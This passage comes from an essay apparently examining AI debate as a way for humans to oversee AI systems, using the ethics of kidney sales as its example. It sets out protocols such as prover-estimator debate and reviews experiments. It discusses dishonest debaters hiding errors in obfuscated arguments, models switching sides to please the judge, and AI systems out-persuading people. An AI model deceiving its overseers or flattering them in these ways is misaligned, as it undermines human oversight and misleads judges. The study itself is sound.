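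Fallibilism gives a judge reason to hear objections, but not necessarily from people who aren't allowed to concede. An inquisitorial judge can invite criticism of her findings, and scientists criticise one another without being assigned sides. A better argument for assigned opponents is that they will look for objections even when everyone else agrees. If a judge and all her advisers find kidney sales repugnant, perhaps only someone assigned to defend the sales will read the follow-up studies.

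The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had some of the powers of an inquisitorial judge. They could question the debaters, tell one of them what they still needed to show, and decide when to stop. But they could not read the story themselves and saw only the passages the debaters showed them. The experiment compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert whose assigned answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles a trial with only one lawyer, so comparing debate with an inquisitorial court would require a judge who could search the story herself.

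A judge in a kidney debate could have that power. She could ask for health records that neither debater had mentioned, or call a seller to testify. According to Tuzet, Haack wants to move American courts slightly in this direction, for example by encouraging judges to appoint independent experts. Giving the judge this power would help bring out facts that both debaters prefer to omit, but it would also give her own prejudices more influence, because she would look where she expected to find something.

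### Must a debater believe anything?

An argument can be good even if the debater does not believe it. If a debater raises the case of a man who sells a kidney because a moneylender has threatened his children, the judge can examine the case herself, and the debater's opinion of it makes no difference. Mill wanted opponents who believe what they say, because such people try hardest and know the most persuasive form of their own view. Training can make an AI system try hard, and experiments can test whether it argues less well against what it would otherwise assert.

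It is also unclear whether an AI system believes anything. For Peirce, a belief has to show in what someone does or expects. Murray Shanahan applied a similar standard in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024). He argued that a bare language model doesn't meet it, because having beliefs about the world requires the ability to update them in light of evidence from the world. Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to the idea in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025). They propose that a model's internal state could count as belief-like if it is accurate enough, coheres with other such states, works the same way across different subjects, and affects what the model does.

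A debater that checks a hospital's records and withdraws any claim they contradict comes closer to Shanahan's standard than a model that only continues a text. But a debater with an assigned side can withdraw only its supporting claims. It must keep defending the same conclusion whatever the records contain, and about that conclusion it behaves as if it had no belief that evidence could change.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws on Rorty's pragmatism to set aside the question of what an AI system really is. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because doing so is useful. Leibo and colleagues compare AI systems to ships, which courts can arrest when the owner is out of reach, although nobody thinks a ship is conscious. A community could likewise require AI debaters to produce sources and correct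 mistakes without deciding whether they believe anything, and this might well improve a debate. But Leibo and colleagues judge descriptions by their usefulness instead of their truth, and they attach no importance to whether inquirers converge. On Peirce's view, calling a debater an inquirer would do nothing to make its claims responsive to experience.

Peirce admired scientists for having nothing at stake in their investigations. An AI debater has no money or body to protect, but its training rewards it for winning the verdict, which gives it a stake in the outcome that a disinterested inquirer should not have.

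### Reporting experience and relaying it

Inquiry into kidney sales needs experience as well as argument, and the debater's own position matters more for experience. Misak describes Peirce's distinction between "real" experience, which comes through the senses, and "ideal" experience, which comes from experiments in the imagination. A debater can contribute to ideal experience by working out what a principle implies in an unfamiliar case. If the result is surprising, the judge can run the same experiment in her own imagination, without needing to know whether the debater was surprised.

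The debater has never sold a kidney, so it cannot contribute first-hand experience of doing so. If it describes the shame of a man whose neighbours have found out about his scar, it is repeating or imitating what people have written. Even if a future system had feelings, they would not be those of a debtor recovering from surgery.

The legal theorist Robert Summers, whom Tuzet cites, gives two reasons for courts to exclude hearsay, a witness's report of what someone else said. A jury is likely to give it too much weight, since nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker, and excluding it may lead the party relying on it to bring that speaker to court. Both reasons apply when a debater quotes a seller. Michael and colleagues let debaters quote short passages that the software marked as word for word, which prevents invented quotations. The marking would not show the judge whether the seller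 was typical or had told the truth, and she could not ask him anything. To let her check, the organisers would have to allow her to question sellers directly, at least on the points that decide the case.

### Must the judge be in doubt?

If inquiry starts in real doubt and the debaters have none, the judge must be the one who doubts. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories partly so that judges could not know the answers beforehand, and in 91 per cent of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. The judge of a debate about kidney sales is unlikely to start so close to 50 per cent, because she may have thought for years that the sales are wrong.

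A judge who already holds a view should not pretend to doubt it, because that would only be paper doubt. But a debate can make her doubt it for real. If a seller's testimony does not fit what she has always assumed, for example, she may begin to inquire halfway through the debate. She counts as an inquirer as long as she could come to doubt her view and would then want to find out more. A judge who has resolved never to change her mind is not an inquirer, and in that respect she is like the debaters.

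Doubt is harder to define in an AI judge. A probability of 50 per cent may mean only that the model has no basis for choosing. That probability looks more like doubt if it leads the system to request another round or another document, as a human judge in Michael and colleagues' experiment could do for a small score penalty.

### The motives of the parts or the responsiveness of the whole

For Peirce and Haack, whether an activity is inquiry depends on its purpose. On their view, debaters who argue for an assigned side are not inquiring, although a judge who wants to know the answer can inquire with the debaters' help. Someone who thinks the debaters and judge together are the inquirer will ask instead whether their verdicts respond to evidence and argument, for example whether the verdict would have been different if sellers' lives had gone differently.

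Wanting the truth is not enough to find it. Five sincere people who read only brokers' reports will probably reach the brokers' conclusion. It is not always necessary either, since a defence lawyer who wants only to win may find the witness who clears an innocent client. Peirce therefore went too far in claiming that only a real desire for knowledge can further it. But motives help predict what a debate will leave out. Opposing partisans will omit whatever embarrasses them both, and somebody who wants the truth has to notice the gap.

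The disagreement matters in practice when no such person is present. Suppose two AI systems debate kidney sales before a third that has learned to predict human verdicts. A ministry then adopts the result without reading the debate. Peirce would say that no one had inquired. Someone who cares only about responsiveness would want to know whether the predicted verdict changes when the evidence changes, and whether it stays the same when a debater only rewords its case to be more appealing.

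## Whether the rules of debate reward claims that would survive

Training rewards an AI debater for winning, so debates help inquiry only if honest answers tend to win. Irving and colleagues predicted that they would. They reasoned that if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details the other has missed when they reach equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Researchers have since proved several results about when this holds, but for idealised debaters and judges, and for questions whose right answer is fixed before the debate begins. The pragmatists' question about kidney sales, whether a belief would survive all further inquiry, is harder to put in that form.

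### What perfect debaters could settle

Suppose Alice and Bob, as Irving and colleagues call the two debaters, disagree about whether it is wrong to let people sell a kidney. Alice thinks it is wrong and opens with one of two arguments. Bob gives one of two replies, and the judge decides. The table lists the judge's assumed decision in each case.

| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|
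| Lenders will press debtors to sell | The law can bar debtors from selling | Alice |
| Lenders will press debtors to sell | Landlords press tenants for money too | Alice |
| Surgery harms sellers' health | The law can require free check-ups | Alice |
| Surgery harms sellers' health | Unpaid donors run the same risk | Bob |

If Alice opens with health, Bob mentions unpaid donors and wins. If she opens with lenders, she wins whatever he replies. A skilful Alice therefore opens with lenders. The judge then hears only two of the tree's six statements, but still reaches the verdict that the whole tree supports. Let H(x, y) = 1 mean that the judge decides for Alice after opening x and reply y. Alice can win if and only if ∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1.

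Longer debates add more alternating quantifiers, and Irving and colleagues used this pattern to relate debate to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P on its own, and those in NP if one powerful system can give it a solution to check. If two perfect debaters argue before it for a polynomial number of turns, it can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation took exponentially long. The proof is short because a standard theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), which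 is true exactly when the first debater can win.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 82,025 primes up to 2²⁰ (a little over a million). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which commits her to a count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After twenty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The check exposes Alice's error, so she would have done better to give the true count at the start.

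*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. In its method, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice and the few entries needed to check it. For a computation of 2²⁰ elementary steps, she reads at most 23 bits. The paper proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes.

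The PSPACE theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem. For each problem in PSPACE, perfect play gives the right answer with some polynomial-time judge, but the theorem doesn't show that a particular person is such a judge for the kidney question. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Still, the result shows that a limited ability to check things does not by itself prevent a judge from judging very complex arguments.

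### Running out of turns

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied what happens when the debate is too short. In their "feature debate", a list of features describes the world, and the right answer to a question is a number that depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one feature per round for N rounds, and cannot lie about it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each feature she sees. Each debater's score depends on how much closer their answer is to her final belief than their opponent's is.

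If the answer depends on at most N features, the truth wins an N-round debate, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If it depends on N + 1 features, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a kidney scheme is acceptable only if it meets five conditions, on consent, payment, follow-up care, lenders and brokers, and it meets them all. In four rounds, its defender can establish only four, say all but the one on brokers. If the opponent doesn't mention that condition either, a judge who thinks it very unlikely that any scheme keeps brokers honest will reject this one.

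Kovařík and Carey describe two other ways a debate can fail. In an unstable debate, each new feature reverses the answer, so a judge who expects no more surprises is confident after every round and changes sides in the next. In a stalling debate, one side raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The other side must spend a turn explaining the solution, and the judge may run out of patience before that side can return to the main point. Kovařík and Carey suggest that designers check whether the debaters' rewards depend heavily on who speaks last. If so, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

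Shorter debates can do well if most features matter little. Suppose each argument halves the range in which one feature could lie, as learning someone's city narrows down their address. Let *L* be the most that the right answer could vary between possible worlds, and suppose that the first feature can account for at most half of *L*, the second for a quarter, and so on. By taking the features in a good order, either debater can ensure that after 1 + 2 + … + *n* rounds the error is at most:

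*L*(*n* + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

With *L* = 1, the error is at most 6/32, or about 0.19, after ten rounds (*n* = 4) and at most 0.006 after 55 rounds (*n* = 10). Kovařík and Carey simplify the bound for N rounds to *L*/2^⌊√N⌋, which gives 0.125 for ten rounds. Their proof does not support that figure, because its last step drops a factor of *n*. The simpler formula is still correct for debates of more than 65 rounds.

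Moral considerations may not shrink in this way. In another version of the model, each feature is an independent piece of evidence, and the judge adds up the strengths of the pieces she hears. Strength is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false. Suppose the judge starts undecided, three considerations of strength 1 favour allowing kidney sales, and twenty of strength 0.3 count against. In a three-round debate each side uses its best three, giving 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, so the judge ends 89 per cent confident that the sales are acceptable. All the evidence together gives 3 − 6 = −3, which would leave her only 5 per cent confident. The side arguing from many small harms loses to the side arguing from a few large benefits, even though nobody has lied and the judge has reasoned perfectly.

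The designers of a debate could avoid these errors if they knew how many considerations mattered and allowed enough rounds. But nobody knows how many matter for the kidney question, and there may be some that no one has thought of.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters also have limited computing power, so an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but no known method could find them in a reasonable time. One debater, Alice, claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors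 into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and she subdivides any range he challenges.

If Alice divides her argument into ten parts at each of three levels, and one of the thousand parts at the bottom contains a mistake, Bob will find it about once in a thousand debates by picking at random. The judge can't just believe him when he says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, honest argument.

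A debate about kidney sales could get stuck in this way. Alice might present an economic model with a thousand steps and conclude that a legal market would end the illegal trade. Bob might cite records from several countries showing that it would not, and Alice might reply with another long argument that the records are misleading. If the judge sided with Alice, the verdict would not survive a proper examination of the model. This is local persuasion, but it works because nobody has time to find the error in the model, rather than by exploiting a prejudice of the judge's.

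### Protocols for debaters with limited power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win without unlimited computing power. They treat human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. If people could verify a solution by judging every step of a long written argument, the honest debater could win with not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the debate, a person would have to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is.

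One of their examples is an AI system that drafts laws, in which a misplaced comma can cost a government millions. In a bill on kidney sales, the critic might point to one clause that lets brokers deduct their expenses from a seller's payment. A person could judge that clause without reading the rest of the bill.

This result requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Debaters can avoid writing everything out by breaking the problem into parts and pursuing only one part at each step until they reach something a person can judge, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

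Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the short path without that weakness. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true, not find the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and breaks that subclaim down. She gains if she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will be inconsistent from one round to the next, and loses if she predicts wrongly. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

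Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again at the next level, it will be off by about 1 percentage point. Alice gains almost nothing by obfuscating, because she too would need to know where the mistake is to benefit from it.

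Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this protocol can win against any estimator if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can, on average, stop her from profiting, whether or not her argument is stable. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

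The stability condition is the hard one to meet in ethics. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that selling a kidney harms the seller's health. The majority disappears if ten of those 40, or 1 in 4, are wrong, so ρ = 4. An argument with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10, because a mistake in any one step ruins it. As ρ grows, the difference in reward between an honest prover and a dishonest one shrinks, and the shrinkage compounds with each level of the debate.

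Many moral arguments are chains of this kind. Someone might argue that consent under threat doesn't count, that a lender's demand is a threat, that no law could prevent such demands, and so on, and conclude that the state should forbid the sales. The protocol rejects delicate arguments, even when a true claim has no others to support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, because people should be suspicious of arguments that are sensitive to small errors in many imprecise judgements. They hope debaters could support delicate mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check. Moral arguments from principle have no such proofs, so they would do better under this protocol if several independent lines of argument led to the same conclusion.

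The guarantee is also limited to an average over many questions. If the conditions almost always hold, training leads the prover to answer more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95 per cent when ε = 0.01. The prover could still answer the kidney question incorrectly.

These protocols use two competing systems partly because the classical methods for checking a single powerful prover fail when a computation consults an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-prover proofs for such computations. If these methods work in practice, checking a long argument will not always require an opponent, but the result will still depend on the oracle's answers.

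### Being right in the limit

Even a perfect debate of fixed length tests a claim only against the challenges that fit within it. In the tree above, Alice wins after two statements. With another turn, Bob might propose a public fund to pay off any lender who threatens a debtor, and the judge might change her mind. If Alice then had another turn, she might reply that lenders would make more threats in order to collect from the fund. On the end-of-inquiry account, a claim's truth depends on whether there is some point after which no challenge to it succeeds. Wright's definition of superassertibility has the same form, and no fixed number of rounds can test whether a claim meets either condition.

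Irving and colleagues do let debaters admit ignorance. If two systems are debating who would win a very long game, one can claim that a hundred moves will not settle it, and then try to keep the game going that long. A debater could similarly argue that the kidney question will still be unsettled when the debate ends. This would prevent some unjustified verdicts, but it would not show whether the question would ever be settled.

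Logicians have a notion of answering a question, called deciding it in the limit, that comes closer to what the pragmatists need. In 1965 Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently described procedures that may change their answers. Such a procedure decides a question in the limit if it changes its answer only finitely many times and its final answer is correct. It need not signal that it has finished.

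For example, suppose a commission wants to know whether any legal scheme will ever leave its kidney sellers no worse off ten years later. It answers "no" until it finds such a scheme, and "yes" from then on. If it never stops looking and would recognise any such scheme, it changes its answer at most once and ends up correct. It can eventually be certain of a correct "yes", but never of a correct "no", even though it has given that answer since the first day. According to Peirce's fallibilism, anyone who holds an indefeasible belief is likewise right but can never be certain of it.

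The philosopher Kevin Kelly made such procedures the basis of a theory of scientific method in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). His approach asks which questions a method could settle, given what the inquirers assume. It can be applied to survival itself. Imagine a yearly debate on kidney sales, and a record with a 1 for each year in which the evidence supports the claim that they are wrong and a 0 for each year in which it doesn't. In this simple model, the claim survives if the record eventually contains only 1s. No procedure that reads the record can decide in the limit whether this will happen:

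1. Suppose some procedure could. Give it a record of 1s until it answers "survives". It must do so eventually, because the record might continue with 1s forever.
2. Then give it 0s until it answers "does not survive", which it must do for the same reason.
3. Go back to 1s until it changes its answer again, and continue in this way without end.
4. The complete record contains infinitely many 0s, so the claim does not survive. But the procedure never settles on that answer, which contradicts the supposition.

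The difficulty disappears if inquirers assume that the record will eventually settle one way or the other. They can then repeat its latest entry each year and will end up with the right answer. Peirce called this kind of assumption a regulative hope. The proof shows that without it, people who repeat the latest entry will still settle on "survives" if the claim survives. But if the evidence goes back and forth forever, so will their answer, and they will never learn that the claim has failed.

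The argument supports reopening verdicts, since a single debate is only one entry in the record, but it gives little reason to trust the latest entry. A procedure that decides a question in the limit could give the wrong answer for a thousand years before reaching the right one. If people knew that the evidence on kidney sales would shift from one side to the other at most three times, they could stop debating after the third shift, but nobody has such a bound for a moral question. How often new debates overturn old verdicts might provide weaker evidence of whether a question is settling.

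### The judge's smallest decisions

The yearly record also depends on each debate correctly identifying what the evidence supports. The theorems guarantee this only if the judge gets the smallest steps right. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their 2018 model are "limited but free of error". The 2023 protocols allow for judgements that vary at random, which repetition can correct. If each of eleven judges independently has a 70 per cent chance of deciding a step correctly, a majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each judge's chance to 30 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 92 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that prover-estimator debate leaves open.

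A debate about kidney sales, unlike one about prime numbers, may end in a principle that the judge can't check directly, such as "adults may sell whatever belongs to them". Suppose the judge accepts the principle and decides for Bob. A year later, she hears about a man who wants to sell his only remaining kidney to pay his children's debts, and she gives up the principle. On Peirce's account, her reaction is moral experience and counts against the earlier verdict. The theorems don't account for such a change of mind, because they treat human judgement as an oracle whose answers stay the same apart from random variation.

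The protocols can therefore deliver the answer that follows from people's present judgements on the smallest steps. Let *O*ₜ be those judgements at time *t*, and *V*(*O*ₜ) the verdict they support once someone has correctly worked out all their implications. The theorems give conditions under which debaters will reach *V*(*O*ₜ) today, but the end-of-inquiry account concerns the verdict that would remain after people had finished revising the judgements themselves in light of experience and argument.

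A debate might do some of that revising, if people can be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments. The 2018 paper left this in doubt, as the first section reported, and it adds that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Since a debate follows only one path, it may also rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies including majority votes, giving more weight to people who judge well, and identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably. They also propose an experiment to test whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. Majority votes will not help with a prejudice that most people share, as the calculation for eleven judges shows. The experiment is more promising, although the experimenters would need to know which answers were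 biased.

Irving and Askell want the judge's answer to represent what she would conclude after ideal reflection, not her first reaction. That aim is much closer to the pragmatists' than *V*(*O*ₜ) is, but none of the theorems connects it to *V*(*O*ₜ). Suppose meeting a kidney seller would change the judge's mind about whether desperate people can consent. A flawless debate held before the meeting may then give the wrong answer, and stronger debaters would only reach that answer more reliably.

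## What experiments with AI debate have shown

The theorems about debate assume that the judge decides each small step correctly. Experiments can show how much debate helps real judges, who make mistakes. Most experiments use questions with known answers, while studies of moral questions can record only whether a verdict changed and what seems to have changed it.

### Stories the judge has not read

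In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and others tested short debates on QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long passages. They reported in separate papers that neither one turn of debate nor two helped people answer the questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, conclude from these papers that short debates may not be enough when people lack full access to the information.

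Michael and colleagues used the same collection in their 2023 experiment, but let the judge decide when to end the debate. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the correct answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after talking to a single consultant, whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultations.

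In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer her final reasoning. In 46 per cent of these debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an argument or a piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer such mistakes. With a single consultant, 52 per cent of the errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and more skilled consultants would probably cause more of these errors.

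For these questions, reading the whole story takes the place of further inquiry. A judge who was wrong would presumably change her verdict if she read it, so 84 per cent accuracy means that about one verdict in six would have changed. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for verdicts on the morality of kidney sales. Michael and colleagues also kept only questions on which all the careful readers agreed, so they would have excluded the many moral questions that divide careful people.

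When GPT-4 argued in place of the human debaters, judges did no better with debate than with a consultant. Michael and colleagues suggested that the model might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving, and later results fit that explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had large language models (LLMs) debate, and included a version of each debate with the two answers in reverse order to control for judges preferring the first one. According to Carro and colleagues, the study found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others, had similar results and also let debaters choose which answer to defend.

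Since then, researchers have trained models to debate through self-play, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did with mathematics problems in 2026. Many of these experiments use an AI judge, which is cheaper than a human one. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that weaker AI judges gain less from debate than people do. A disappointing result with an AI judge therefore does not show that debate would fail with a human judge.

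### Claims on which the judge already has an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have firm opinions. Experts had checked the 121 claims against journal articles. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges, from 650 candidates. Each judge recorded an answer and a confidence level, followed three rounds of argument between two GPT-4o debaters who could cite sources, and then answered again. In the comparison sessions, a single GPT-4o advisor argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The results come from 448 sessions of each kind.

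| Judges | Correct before and after a debate (%) | Correct before and after a single advisor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptics | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. A single advisor made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Debate's advantage over the single advisor was therefore large among mainstream judges, but among sceptics it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

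Debate seems to have helped most when judges started with the right answer. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single advisor. Mainstream judges who were right kept their answer only 39.5 per cent of the time when a mistaken advisor contradicted them.

Debate was less effective against confident mistakes. Judges who were wrong at the start and at least 70 per cent confident corrected themselves in a third of debates and in 42 per cent of sessions with one advisor, although this difference may also be due to chance. A judge who has been sure for years that kidney sales are harmless may be just as hard to persuade, even if the other side has the better arguments.

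Rahman and colleagues also gave some AI judges personas with the backgrounds and beliefs of different kinds of people. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without personas.

The answers came from published research, so judges who moved towards them moved towards what inquiry so far supports. This is better evidence than agreement with a story, because the judges had real convictions to overcome. But about 30 per cent of the verdicts were still wrong after a debate, and the experiment doesn't show whether a second debate would have corrected those errors or reversed the corrections made in the first.

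### Models debating moral questions

Carro and colleagues tested whether debaters argue more successfully for the answers they would give outside a debate. They could not measure accuracy because their questions were subjective. They began with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that all four language models answered consistently when the wording changed. They counted a model's usual answer as its belief, which they acknowledge is a weak test of belief.

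Every pair of models debated each question, with three turns for each side, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their usual answer. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge may have favoured the same answers as the debaters, perhaps because of similar training. They also had a version of GPT-5 compare individual arguments, and it rated those that a model had made against its usual answer as clearer and more relevant. This makes the judge's bias a more plausible explanation, because if the clearer arguments tended to lose, something other than clarity was deciding the debates.

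Speaking second was also an advantage. When one debater could read the other's latest statement before replying, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings by more than chance would explain. Kovařík and Carey had suggested treating a strong advantage of this kind as a sign that a debate is not tracking the truth. Designers can reduce the advantage by having both sides write at the same time.

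Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model as someone likely to reject its usual answer, then asked which side it preferred to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did when told nothing about the judge. This is a problem for the original rules of debate, which let each system pick its own answer. If both systems defend what the judge already thinks about kidney sales, she will hear no challenge to it.

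In other experiments, the models try to agree with each other, without a judge. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used the 1,000 posts that had most divided readers of "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. In most of the debates, two models each gave a verdict with an explanation. If they disagreed, they read each other's answers and tried again, for up to four rounds.

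How often a verdict changed depended mainly on which model gave it. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6 per cent of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent of debates. Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at first on 34 per cent of the posts, so Claude changed its verdict in about five out of six disagreements.

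This may not mean that GPT-4.1 had the better arguments, because the results were very different when the models answered in turn. When GPT-4.1 saw Claude's verdict before giving its own, they agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they answered independently. When Claude went second, they agreed in the first round only 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore adopted Claude's verdicts readily before it had given one of its own and almost never afterwards, which suggests that the timing of Claude's arguments mattered more than their content.

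The models changed their verdicts more often when told to value agreement as much as correctness, but they did not agree more often. They changed their verdicts less often when told to prioritize convincing their opponent.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also looked at which values the models mentioned, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the values the two models mentioned grew by 30 to 60 per cent. One model's reasons may have persuaded the other, but the overlap would also grow if a model adopted the other's verdict without being persuaded by its reasons and then repeated them.

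Speaking order does not always have an effect. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had models debate moral questions while playing different characters, and reversing the order made no significant difference to their confidence or to how often they agreed. These are averages, so individual verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions. Models also differed from one another in earlier work. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), Liu, Zhu and colleagues held two-round debates on 472 moral scenarios in Chinese, with an opponent that always argued for the option a model had rejected. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly kept to their choices, while two Chinese models, Ernie and ChatGLM, were less decisive.

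### Why a model changes its moral verdict

In a debate, a model receives an argument and learns who holds the view and how many others agree. Wang and Koch (2026) varied these separately in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed each model an argument for a different position. The models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards a position one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24 per cent of the way towards one at least four points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the position argued for in 157 trials at that greater distance.

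To check whether the arguments for distant positions were simply worse, Wang and Koch had another model rate each argument's clarity and persuasiveness. The ratings accounted for little of the effect. In a small comparison with 17 factual questions, distance made no significant difference for most of the models tested. An AI judge influenced by distance might accept a small change to the rules on kidney sales and reject a large one, even if the case for the large one was just as good.

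Wang and Koch also told models that somebody had already given a particular answer, always one the model did not prefer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 91 per cent of the time when told it was GPT-4o's own earlier answer, 44 per cent when told it was the user's, and 17 per cent when told it was another AI's. Five newer models were harder to mislead, adopting an answer described as their own between 12 and 42 per cent of the time.

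In a further study, each model gave an answer and then received responses from three peers, between none and all of whom agreed with it. Two less capable models lost confidence steadily as more peers disagreed. Five more capable models held their position as long as one peer agreed, and some became more confident when one peer agreed than when all three did. When all three peers disagreed, the more capable models lost most of their confidence in their first answer in 41.5 per cent of trials, and the less capable models in 91.5 per cent.

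Agreement among independent judges can be a good reason to reconsider, but these peers were copies of the same model, and Wang and Koch had told them what to argue, so their number was not evidence of anything. A debater could exploit such habits by presenting its conclusion as a small step from what the judge has already said, or as something everyone else accepts. This local persuasion would work whether or not kidney sales were wrong.

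### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems have also become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each kind of persuader raised agreement compared with the control group.

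| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of two experiments) | 13.9 |

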